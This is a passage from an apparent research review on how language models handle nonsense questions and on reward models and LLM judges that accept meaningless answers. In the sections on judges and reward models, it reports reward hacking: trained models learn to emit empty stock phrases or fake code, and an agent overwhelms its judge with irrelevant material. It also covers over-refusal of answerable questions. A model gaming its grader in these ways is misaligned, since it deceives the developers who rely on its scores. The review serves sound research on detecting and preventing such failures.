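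A system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's message) describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, without making them wrongly decline many more questions. Kirichenko and colleagues think this is unlikely to fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. They may be right, but if a paragraph of instructions can get the models to abstain, they must have had some of the ability already.

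In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested open and commercial models on four parts of AbstentionBench and a set of mathematics problems with missing premises. The models solved most of the complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones.

### Rewarding a refusal that explains itself

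Zhai and colleagues tried to train a model directly to decline unanswerable questions. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, on 4,600 worked examples, in which the right response to a faulty question was "I don't know" followed by what was missing. They then used reinforcement learning on a mix of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 for a correct explanation. On an answerable question, it earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for saying "I don't know".

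The table gives results on their own test, as percentages. The last column counts only refusals that also identified the fault.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Declined with right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
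| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Full training, no penalty for declining | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), for comparison | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

The very small model improved from 9.4% to 68.1%, scoring higher than a model more than 200 times its size. Most of that gain needs no training, since five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model to 59.2%. Training added another 9 points and also improved the explanations and the accuracy on answerable questions.

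Zhai and colleagues describe the increase in wrongly declined questions as modest, since the original model already declined 18.8% of the answerable ones. But that model is a poor baseline because it declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals were close to useless. A better comparison is the version trained without unanswerable questions, which wrongly declined only 0.5% and answered 67.5% correctly. Compared with that version, the model trained to abstain wrongly declined about 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions, and its accuracy was about 10 points lower.

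The same row is also the clearest evidence about what causes the fault. The model declined 4.4% of unanswerable questions when its training included none, and 68.1% when its training included some. Reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with abstention, as long as the training data includes questions the model should decline.

The ability to decline unanswerable questions carried over only partly to tests that the model had never trained on. Refusals of these questions rose by 10.1 and 9.1 points on two such tests, compared with 58.7 points on a test built from the same sources as the training data. The original model already declined 82.3% on one of the two, which left little room for improvement, but only 30.0% on the other, where a much larger gain was possible.

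### Judging the question before solving it

Gu and colleagues trained models to assess whether a question contains enough information before trying to answer it. The model writes a short assessment ending in "answerable" or "unanswerable", and after "unanswerable" it must stop and decline. It learns this format from 1,091 examples, then trains by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, some with a missing premise. The reward depends on whether the model follows the format, whether it acts in line with its assessment, and the outcome. A small extra term favors shorter replies when the model wrongly answers an unanswerable question and longer ones when it gets an answerable question wrong.

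| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete questions declined: original | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| With a prompt to check for missing information | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data | 52.7% | 63.6% |
| Judging first | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| Complete questions answered: original → judging first | 100% → 92.4% | 100% → 94.7% |
| Complete questions correct: original → judging first | 91.8% → 86.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |

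A prompt did as well as or slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which matches what Zhai and colleagues found with their five examples. Judging first beat both by a wide margin on the DeepSeek model and by a smaller one on Qwen. It also cut the average reply to an incomplete question from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350, because the model no longer wrote pages trying to solve it.

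The test covered history, science and medical cases, while the training problems were mainly mathematical, so some of the ability must have transferred. But all of the faulty questions lacked information, and none asked about a measure that doesn't exist. A check for missing information may well pass that kind of question, because the question can include every detail it seems to need.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on incomplete problems did not visibly harm the models' performance in mathematics. Gu and colleagues tested the two models on 450 olympiad-level problems, with eight attempts at each. The share solved at least once rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for Qwen (two more problems) and from 76.7% to 77.8% for DeepSeek (five more). They interpret this as a mild improvement, but differences that small could easily be chance, particularly as they trained each model only once. They report this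 result only for ordinary reinforcement learning, and not for judging first, which lowered scores on complete questions by four to five points.

### The price of wrongly declined questions

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many questions are faulty. If fabricating an answer to a faulty question is as bad as losing a correct answer, judging first helps the DeepSeek model once about 7% of questions are faulty. Abstain-R1 does better than the version trained without unanswerable questions once about 14% are faulty.

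As with outlier detectors, false alarms make up a larger share of refusals when unanswerable questions are rare. If one question in ten had no answer, only 27% of the questions that Abstain-R1 declined would be unanswerable, compared with 56% and 60% for the two models that judge first. A user who was repeatedly told that good questions were defective would soon stop believing the model and ignore its correct refusals too.

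Developers can move this balance through the reward. Let $u$ be the probability that a question has no answer, $a$ the chance that the model could answer it correctly if it has one, $r$ the reward for rightly declining and $d$ the penalty for wrongly declining. Declining pays when

$$u > \frac{a+d}{a+d+r}$$

With $r = 1$ and $d = 1$, a model that would certainly solve a valid version of the question should decline if the probability that the question is faulty is above two-thirds. Without the penalty, this threshold drops to one half, and it is much lower for hard questions. If the model has only a 10% chance of solving a valid version, it should decline once the probability that the question is faulty reaches about 9%. This incentive to treat hard questions as faulty probably explains why Abstain-R1 declined 36.2% of answerable questions when trained without the penalty.

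In both studies, a wrong guess on a clearly valid but too difficult question scores 0, while "I don't know" scores −1. The training that teaches a model to reject faulty questions therefore also penalizes it for admitting ignorance, more harshly than ordinary right-or-wrong grading does. Developers could instead reward "this question has no answer" and "I can't answer this question" separately, and penalize only the first on valid questions. They would also have to penalize wrong guesses, or the model would still gain nothing by admitting that it can't answer.

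### BullshitBench

*BullshitBench v2*, by Peter Gostev (petergpt), tests models on a stronger form of nonsense than questions with a missing number. It has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev wrote them using 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it can't work. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge that still goes along with the premise, or acceptance of the nonsense.

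Arena reports the share of replies with clear pushback. The results below are the best or latest it gives for each developer, plus an earlier model's result where it names one.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Alibaba | | 78% (Qwen 3.5) |
| xAI | | 67% (Grok 4.20, multi-agent) |
| OpenAI | 12% (GPT-4o) | 48% (GPT-5.4) |
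| Google | 15% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 48% (Gemini 3 Pro), then 37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | | 13% (DeepSeek V3.2) |

According to The Stack, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, when Claude models began to do better than the rest. Arena says that OpenAI and Google have not improved much. That seems to understate OpenAI's improvement, since its rejection rate quadrupled, but progress was uneven. The chat version of GPT-5.5, which Gostev added in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, fewer than GPT-5.4 had.

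Larger models tended to do better, with big exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. For most developers other than Anthropic, letting a model reason for longer reduced its score. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to try to solve whatever they receive, which is close to Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation.

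### Noticing nonsense or refusing it openly

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the test of the same name, analyzes 8,000 published replies and argues that the scores depend heavily on style. Gostev's charts refer to a "detection rate", but graders were instructed to give zero to a reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, proposed a definition, and built a scoring system on it. All three graders gave it zero, the same score as a reply that doesn't flag the nonsense at all.

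Orbis used pattern matching and found explicit signs of detection in 194 of 3,242 zero-scored replies, or 6%. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" and "analogy" raised this to 25%. But those extra words appeared more often in failed replies than in successful ones, so they are poor evidence of detection.

The critique is right about the label, but judging by its own numbers, a correction probably wouldn't change the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models average 1.352 and DeepSeek's 0.428. If the 6% counted as partial challenges, the averages would be 1.364 and 0.483. Using the wider search would raise DeepSeek's average only to 0.668. A pattern search can miss doubts phrased in unexpected ways, and no search of the replies can find doubts that the model never wrote down. Still, one sentence calling the term non-standard does little to help a user who receives a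 scoring system for a quantity that doesn't exist. Orbis concedes that grading what the user sees is a defensible choice for safety.

The general argument about reasoning is more persuasive than its main example. Orbis compared 25 pairs of the same model at different levels of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no real difference in 6. Scores tended to fall where reasoning lengthened the replies. The grading rule is based on whether the answer outweighs the objection, so part of the apparent harm may come from objections being harder to notice in long replies. In the main example, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a question outright without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and began to answer it. Orbis credits the second reply with deeper understanding, but it reads more as if reasoning led the model to accept the premise.

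Orbis found no sign that using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a grader favored Anthropic. The Claude grader scored Anthropic's models 0.045 points lower than the other two graders did. The GPT grader scored OpenAI's models 0.261 points higher than the others did. Agreement among the graders was mediocre, with a split verdict on 30% of replies, so small differences between models mean little.

A more serious limitation is that every question in the test is nonsense, so a model that challenged the premise of everything it read would get a perfect score. A high score can't show whether the model also rejects good questions.

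### How often current models guess

The AA-Omniscience test, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures the other ability, admitting ignorance about facts. The questions are difficult but have answers. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

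$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate on the older questions fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so the newer model did not lower its rate by declining questions it could have answered.

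The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with $c = 1$. According to the published figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong and declined or partly answered the remaining 10%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

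Which model is better depends on $c$, the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable answers more questions correctly, so it scores higher when the penalty is less than about half a point. Above that, Carbon scores higher. At $c = 3$, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 2.

The hallucination rate complicates such comparisons because it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Two models with the same rate may therefore have given wrong answers to quite different questions. A model that answers more questions correctly has only the hardest ones left, and it may be less able to detect that it can't answer them.

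### Whether the two abilities go together

The two tests suggest that rejecting nonsense and admitting ignorance are separate skills. Anthropic leads on BullshitBench by a wide margin, yet one of its strongest models guesses at most of the facts it doesn't know. Google's models rarely guess, but Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly rejected only 37% of the nonsense questions. This comparison is between developers rather than individual models. The Google and Anthropic models in the October results are newer than those in Arena's account, and their developers may have improved them at both tasks.

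Other evidence supports this. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested could be very good at declining questions about things nobody knows but very poor at noticing missing patient details. The skills also draw on different information. A model has to assess its own knowledge to admit ignorance, but it needs enough knowledge of company law to reject a question about fiduciary intensity with confidence that the term is meaningless. Ignorance can therefore make nonsense harder to recognize. A developer who used the rewards in Abstain-R1 would also train one skill while discouraging the other.

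These leaderboards don't show which training produced a good score. Anthropic could have changed the training data, the rewards, the size of the model and much else between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Orbis credits Anthropic's published emphasis on honesty over flattery, which is plausible, but there is no experimental evidence for it in a policy document. By Anthropic's account, several Chinese developers trained models on large numbers of Claude's replies. Those models averaged 0.646 on BullshitBench, compared with 0.656 for models with no known link to Claude, so imitating Claude's replies evidently didn't teach them to challenge nonsense. This may be because few of the copied replies were responses to nonsense.

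Developers could also raise a score by training on the test, since all the BullshitBench questions are public. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private and checks for this. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

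## Reward models that give high scores to meaningless answers

Training a model to abstain requires a grader. Zhai and colleagues used a language model to check their model's explanations. If the checker had accepted empty explanations, training would have taught their model to write them. The same risk arises whenever developers train one model on another's scores.

### What a reward model does

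A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $R(x,y)$. As Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The loss falls as the preferred answer's lead grows:

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

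Developers then train the answering model $\pi$ to maximize its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its original version $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

When a question has a known answer, a language model can act as a judge instead. It compares the new answer with the known one and outputs yes or no, which gives a reward of 1 or 0.

The preference pairs cover only a small part of what a model could write. The reward model's training loss doesn't constrain the score of a string unlike any answer in those pairs, just as a classifier's training loss doesn't constrain its output for static.

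### Why training magnifies the error

A classifier that is wrongly confident about one input in a million does little harm if such inputs turn up by chance. In reinforcement learning, however, the model being trained produces the inputs, and it learns to produce whatever scores well. The policy that maximizes the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose one answer in a million is gibberish, and the reward model scores it 2 points above all other answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of gibberish by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so more than 99% of answers would be gibberish. The model can reach this optimum only if it happens to write some gibberish during training, since it can't learn from a reward it never receives.

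Random errors are much less harmful because the model can't learn to cause them. If a judge accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, regardless of what the answers look like, the average reward for a right answer is still $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ higher than for a wrong one. With error rates of 30% and 10%, the difference is 0.6, so training is slower but still favors right answers.

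*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems, using a checker whose mistakes were controlled. Rejecting right answers mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Accepting wrong answers could be far worse. In one test, the checker accepted any answer containing a word associated with computer code, and the model learned to write fake code with invented results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives that model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When the accepted word was a polite opening, accuracy reached 64.3%, because the model could add the word to correct working.

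Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the model produced the rewarded pattern at the start, and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. Patterns that went with wrong answers made training collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare. Meaningless answers are always wrong, so the danger is greatest when a model already produces them fairly often. The checker's overall error rate predicted the harm poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number caused fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but it did more harm. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

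### Judges that accept almost nothing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered that a judge model can accept meaningless answers when a training run failed. They were training a model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers were a single stock phrase that introduced reasoning but gave none. The judge accepted about 90% of the model's empty answers. A small penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent the collapse.

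A range of judges then evaluated ten near-empty answers, each consisting of blank space, punctuation or a stock opening, on five sets of questions. None contained any part of a solution, so the judges should have rejected them all.

| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
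| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 ordinary judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 near-empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All of these judges are old by now, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The 72B Qwen model was much easier to fool than the 7B one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the answer they are supposed to grade. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72B model's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five attempts lowered the 72B model's average to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

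### Training a judge on near-empty answers

The last row of the table shows the effect of negative training. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task. They labeled these sentences "no" and added them to 160,000 ordinary judgments. None of the ten test answers appeared in the training data.

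Most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model seems to come from the ordinary judgments, which alone brought the average down to 1.1%, though the comparison is not exact because the untrained model also used a different prompt. Adding the near-empty answers removed most of the remaining acceptances. On the open-ended questions, the hardest set for this judge, it reduced acceptance from 5.2% to 0.7%.

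The added negatives hardly changed how well the judge scored ordinary answers. Its agreement with human graders on 500 answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.90 with the added negatives and 0.91 without them. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on one public test and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder one. This is a much better tradeoff than most of the classifiers and language models described earlier achieved, perhaps because a judge with a reference answer is unlikely to confuse an empty answer with a good one.

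But all ten test answers were very short, like the negatives, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would reject a long meaningless answer. In training for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to overwhelm its judge with irrelevant material, and the developers had to add a separate style check to stop it.

Zhao and colleagues also never trained a model against their improved judge. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, trained models against a judge hardened in a similar way. Over ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. There were eight collapses across two datasets with the original judge, and none with the hardened one. But a new search found strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

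### Scores that change with the wording

Reward models also fail in the opposite way, by reacting to differences that people consider irrelevant. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs of answers from a standard test in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing both or adding typing errors to both. All ten leading reward models it tested became less accurate. In mathematics, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73% when the right and wrong answers swapped the formats used to state their results. The reward models had apparently learned to associate a certain format with right answers.

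Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. If $s$ is the score that people gave the answer, the loss is

$$\bigl(R(x,y)-s\bigr)^2+\alpha\bigl(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\bigr)^2$$

The first term keeps the reward model from giving every answer the same score. The table compares ordinary training with this version, using $\alpha = 10$.

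| Type of question | Original pairs: ordinary → paraphrase training | Altered pairs: ordinary → paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Accuracy on altered pairs rose by three to four points in three categories but fell on safety, where the reward model had no specific training data. Accuracy on the original pairs fell in every category. Wu and colleagues emphasize that the gap between original and altered pairs shrank by about half on chat, but part of that came from the lower accuracy on original pairs. Oddly, on reasoning questions, the accuracy lost to paraphrasing itself grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points, while the average loss from other changes shrank from 21.9 to 16.6.

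The new reward model, trained on paraphrases, also led to better answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 candidate answers, or supplied such picks as training data, the new model's answers won up to 59% of comparisons. The Llama model that judged the comparisons had also written the training paraphrases, so its preferences might have favored the new reward model. Picking from 64 answers also pushes much less strongly toward high scores than reinforcement learning, which can move a model far from anything it would originally have written.

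Under stronger pressure, paraphrase training looks less useful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models with programs that edit a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, keeping the edits that raise its score most. They left paraphrases out of their combined training method because of "limited robustness gains". The combined method included typing errors, swapped tokens and inserted irrelevant sentences. For these edits, they penalized the reward model only when the altered answer $y'$ outscored the original:

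$$\max\bigl(0,\;R(x,y')-R(x,y)\bigr)^2$$

This suits damaged answers better than requiring equal scores, because an irrelevant sentence can reasonably lower a score but should never raise it. Language models trained against the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking.

Training a reward model to score paraphrases equally also doesn't correct a score that was wrong to begin with. If the model overrates an empty answer, this training can spread the high score to other empty answers, much as consistency training makes an answering model repeat its own mistakes.

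### Sampled and optimized nonsense

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave random tokens low scores but scored gibberish produced by optimization above good reference answers. A developer who checks a reward model only with random strings could therefore miss this failure.

Random sampling estimates how common high-scoring nonsense is, but an optimizer can find it even when it is very rare. If 1,000 random strings all score low, a developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such strings score high. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in $10^{50}$ scored high, there would be $10^{50}$ of them, and an optimizer could find one by following small increases in the score. For the same reason, random strings are poor negative examples for training,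 as noise was for image classifiers.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably show whether it is suitable for training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions with various judges. Two of the judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B itself, agreed about equally well with stronger reference judges. Training with Gemma gave one of the best results, but training with Qwen3 8B as the judge left the model worse than before. The study doesn't establish why. Cheap judges often worked nearly as well as expensive ones, so an imperfect judge does not always lead to collapse. However, the reference judges also graded the trained models, so the results would not reveal any fault that those judges failed to detect.

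A better test is to train a model against the judge and have people read the answers that score highest. Rewording those answers and scoring them again also helps. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained in training, which means that much of the apparent progress depended on wording.

### Penalizing disagreement

Developers can also distrust a high score when several reward models disagree about it. They train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random starts or different parts of the data, and combine the scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One uses the lowest score. The other subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average:

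$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_k(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k\bigl[R_k(x,y)\bigr]$$

Neither method requires examples of nonsense or human judgments of what is meaningless. This is an advantage over negative training, which depends on having the right negative examples.

Penalizing uncertainty seems to matter more than averaging the reward models' scores. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), models still learned to exploit the average score, and adding the penalty stopped this. The penalty may have discouraged unusual answers, whether good or bad. Ensembles also need more memory and computation than a single reward model.

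Disagreement between reward models is informative mainly for strange answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, was −0.70 for answers designed to exploit one of the reward models but −0.05 for ordinary answers, where a penalty would add little but noise. So instead of penalizing disagreement, they trained an attacking model to write answers that one reward model scored high and another scored low, then added about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected answers. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps without reward hacking. But because this method relies on disagreement, it will tend to miss nonsense that both reward models overrate.

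Taking the lowest score in an ensemble also helps only if at least one member scores the answer correctly. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. This corresponds to an average correlation $\rho$ of about 0.44 between their errors, by the usual formula $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$.

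## Whether the training removes the fault or only hides it

Most of the training described so far improved the behavior it targeted. Classifiers became less confident about word salad, language models declined more unanswerable questions, and judges stopped accepting blank answers. But a model can learn to respond well to nonsense without changing how it handles other inputs.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer classifier that scored well on test images but relied on rulers. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler beside a spot they already suspect, so a ruler in the photograph predicts cancer. Suppose the developers notice that the classifier labels a picture of a ruler on an empty table "cancer", and they train it to be uncertain about such pictures. This training could hide the fault in three ways.

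### Three ways to hide a fault

The classifier might still rely on rulers when it looks at skin. Let $\ell$ be the evidence it takes from the spot, let $r$ be 1 if the picture contains a ruler and 0 otherwise, and suppose the probability of cancer is $\sigma(\ell + 2r)$, with the same function $\sigma$ as in the reward-model loss. A lone ruler has $\ell = 0$ and $r = 1$, so it gets a probability of 0.88. Now let $s$ be 1 if the picture shows skin and 0 otherwise. The classifier can satisfy the new training perfectly by switching to

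$$\sigma\bigl(s\,(\ell + 2r)\bigr)$$

A lone ruler then gets exactly 0.5, the training target. Every photograph of skin gets the same probability as before, and a ruler still multiplies the odds of cancer by $e^2$, about 7.4.

The fault might also move to inputs just outside the training set. For example, if the ruler lies on a leather sofa and the classifier mistakes the leather for skin, $s$ is 1 and the probability is 0.88 again.

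Finally, the developers might lose a warning sign. Before the training, anyone who tested the classifier on the lone ruler could see the problem. Afterward, the classifier passes that test, so the next person to inspect it has less reason to suspect a fault.

| What may have happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model still relies on the bad cue | Add or remove the cue in ordinary inputs, measure accuracy on valid but unusual inputs, and examine the model's internal representations |
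| The fault has moved | Try kinds of nonsense left out of training, and repeat the search that found the fault |
| A warning sign has gone | Plant a known fault in a model, train the model, and see whether inspectors can still find the fault |

The experiments described so far provide more evidence about whether the training only hides the fault than about whether it removes it. A second round of input reduction still found defective questions, and models trained on one kind of word salad often missed another. Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy under covariate shift, which bears on whether the training removes the fault, because a model that had learned what makes an input meaningful should not become worse at recognizing familiar objects in a new style.

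### Confidence in 5% of a photograph

Carter and colleagues looked for bad cues with a method much like input reduction. A program deleted pixels from small CIFAR-10 photographs, starting with the pixels that mattered least to a network's answer, until only 5% remained. An 18-layer network classified 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full photographs, and was slightly more confident about the remnants. Four people who tried to sort the remnants into the ten classes got 19.2% right.

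One argument that the remnants, the few pixels a network selected from each photograph, contain real statistical patterns is that new networks trained only on remnants reached 95.0% accuracy on remnants of the test images. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the original network chose the pixels after processing the full photograph. Its choice can therefore reveal its answer, and a new network may have learned to infer the answer from that choice. A second copy of the original network, trained on full photographs, classified only 25.8% of the first copy's remnants correctly, so much of the information seems specific to the network that picked the pixels. Sparse pixels do contain some general information, since a network trained on a random 5% of each photograph's pixels classified 51% of images correctly.

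A network trained to resist imperceptible changes to images still classified tiny remnants of images with high confidence. Carter and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, deleting a random 20% of the pixels from each photograph in both training and testing. The network then needed more of the picture to reach a given confidence. Its accuracy fell by one point on ordinary photographs but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ones. A genuine repair should produce this pattern on valid but unusual inputs, whereas outlier exposure produced the opposite pattern. Some of the gain may not extend to other kinds of damage, because random deletion resembles some of the kinds in the test.

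In the same study, networks reached a given confidence from fewer pixels on photographs they got wrong than on those they got right, so a label that rests on very few pixels deserves suspicion. Training a network to be uncertain about all sparse images could remove this warning sign. Every photograph would require more pixels, and the difference in pixel counts between right and wrong answers could shrink, even if the network still identified pizzas partly by the plate and the table, as one in the study did. Carter and colleagues didn't test this. They do warn of a similar problem in explaining a network's decisions, where a method that favors regions people find sensible can convince users that the network works as intended when it doesn't.

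### Learned uncertainty as outlier detection

One way to avoid the accuracy loss of outlier exposure was to have the network output a distribution over possible class probabilities and use the distribution's spread as a separate signal. Advocates of evidential deep learning, a closely related family of methods, interpret this spread as epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. If they were right, such a network would be uncertain about static because it lacked relevant experience, as a real repair requires.

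Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that this interpretation is wrong for most of the family. These networks output a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and a larger total means a narrower spread. With a common choice of loss, the best possible output is

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{P(k\mid x)}{\lambda}$$

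where $P(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\lambda$ is a constant that the developer picks. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the total is 110 for every familiar input. The formula does not include the amount of training data, although uncertainty from a lack of knowledge should shrink as data accumulates. In their experiments, the measured uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, while accuracy improved.

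Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are outlier detectors, much like the energy method tried on the apple leaves. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches a compatible result and adds that detection needs only the relative order of the scores, which probably explains why the methods do well at it. A detector is still useful, but it learns which inputs to flag from examples or from the design of the loss, and its score doesn't measure how much the network has learned about an input.

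Shen and colleagues' remedy is to train many networks on different random parts of the data, measure how much they disagree, and teach a single network to reproduce the disagreement. It was among the best methods they tested, though it takes much more computation. It works only if the networks agree on familiar inputs and continue to disagree on strange ones as the data grows. Li and colleagues doubt that the disagreement will last. They argue that with unlimited data, only one setting of the model's parameters remains plausible, so the uncertainty vanishes for outliers too. In their experiment, outlier detection got worse as the training set grew.

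That experiment varied only the last layer of a network, which has few parameters for the data to determine. Carter and colleagues' results support Shen's side of the argument, at least for whole networks trained on ordinary amounts of data. Two networks of the same design, both about 95% accurate on full photographs, disagreed about most of the remnants. Disagreement can therefore reveal that a confident answer depends on cues specific to one network, without anyone first having to collect examples of nonsense.

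### Detectors under deliberate search

A detector that works on accidental outliers may fail completely when someone looks for inputs that defeat it. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) altered images imperceptibly to fool detectors attached to CIFAR-10 classifiers, disguising outliers as familiar images and familiar images as outliers. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over six collections of outliers. A score near zero means that, in almost every pair of an outlier and a familiar image, the detector ranked the outlier as more familiar.

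| Training | Nothing altered | Outliers altered | Familiar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
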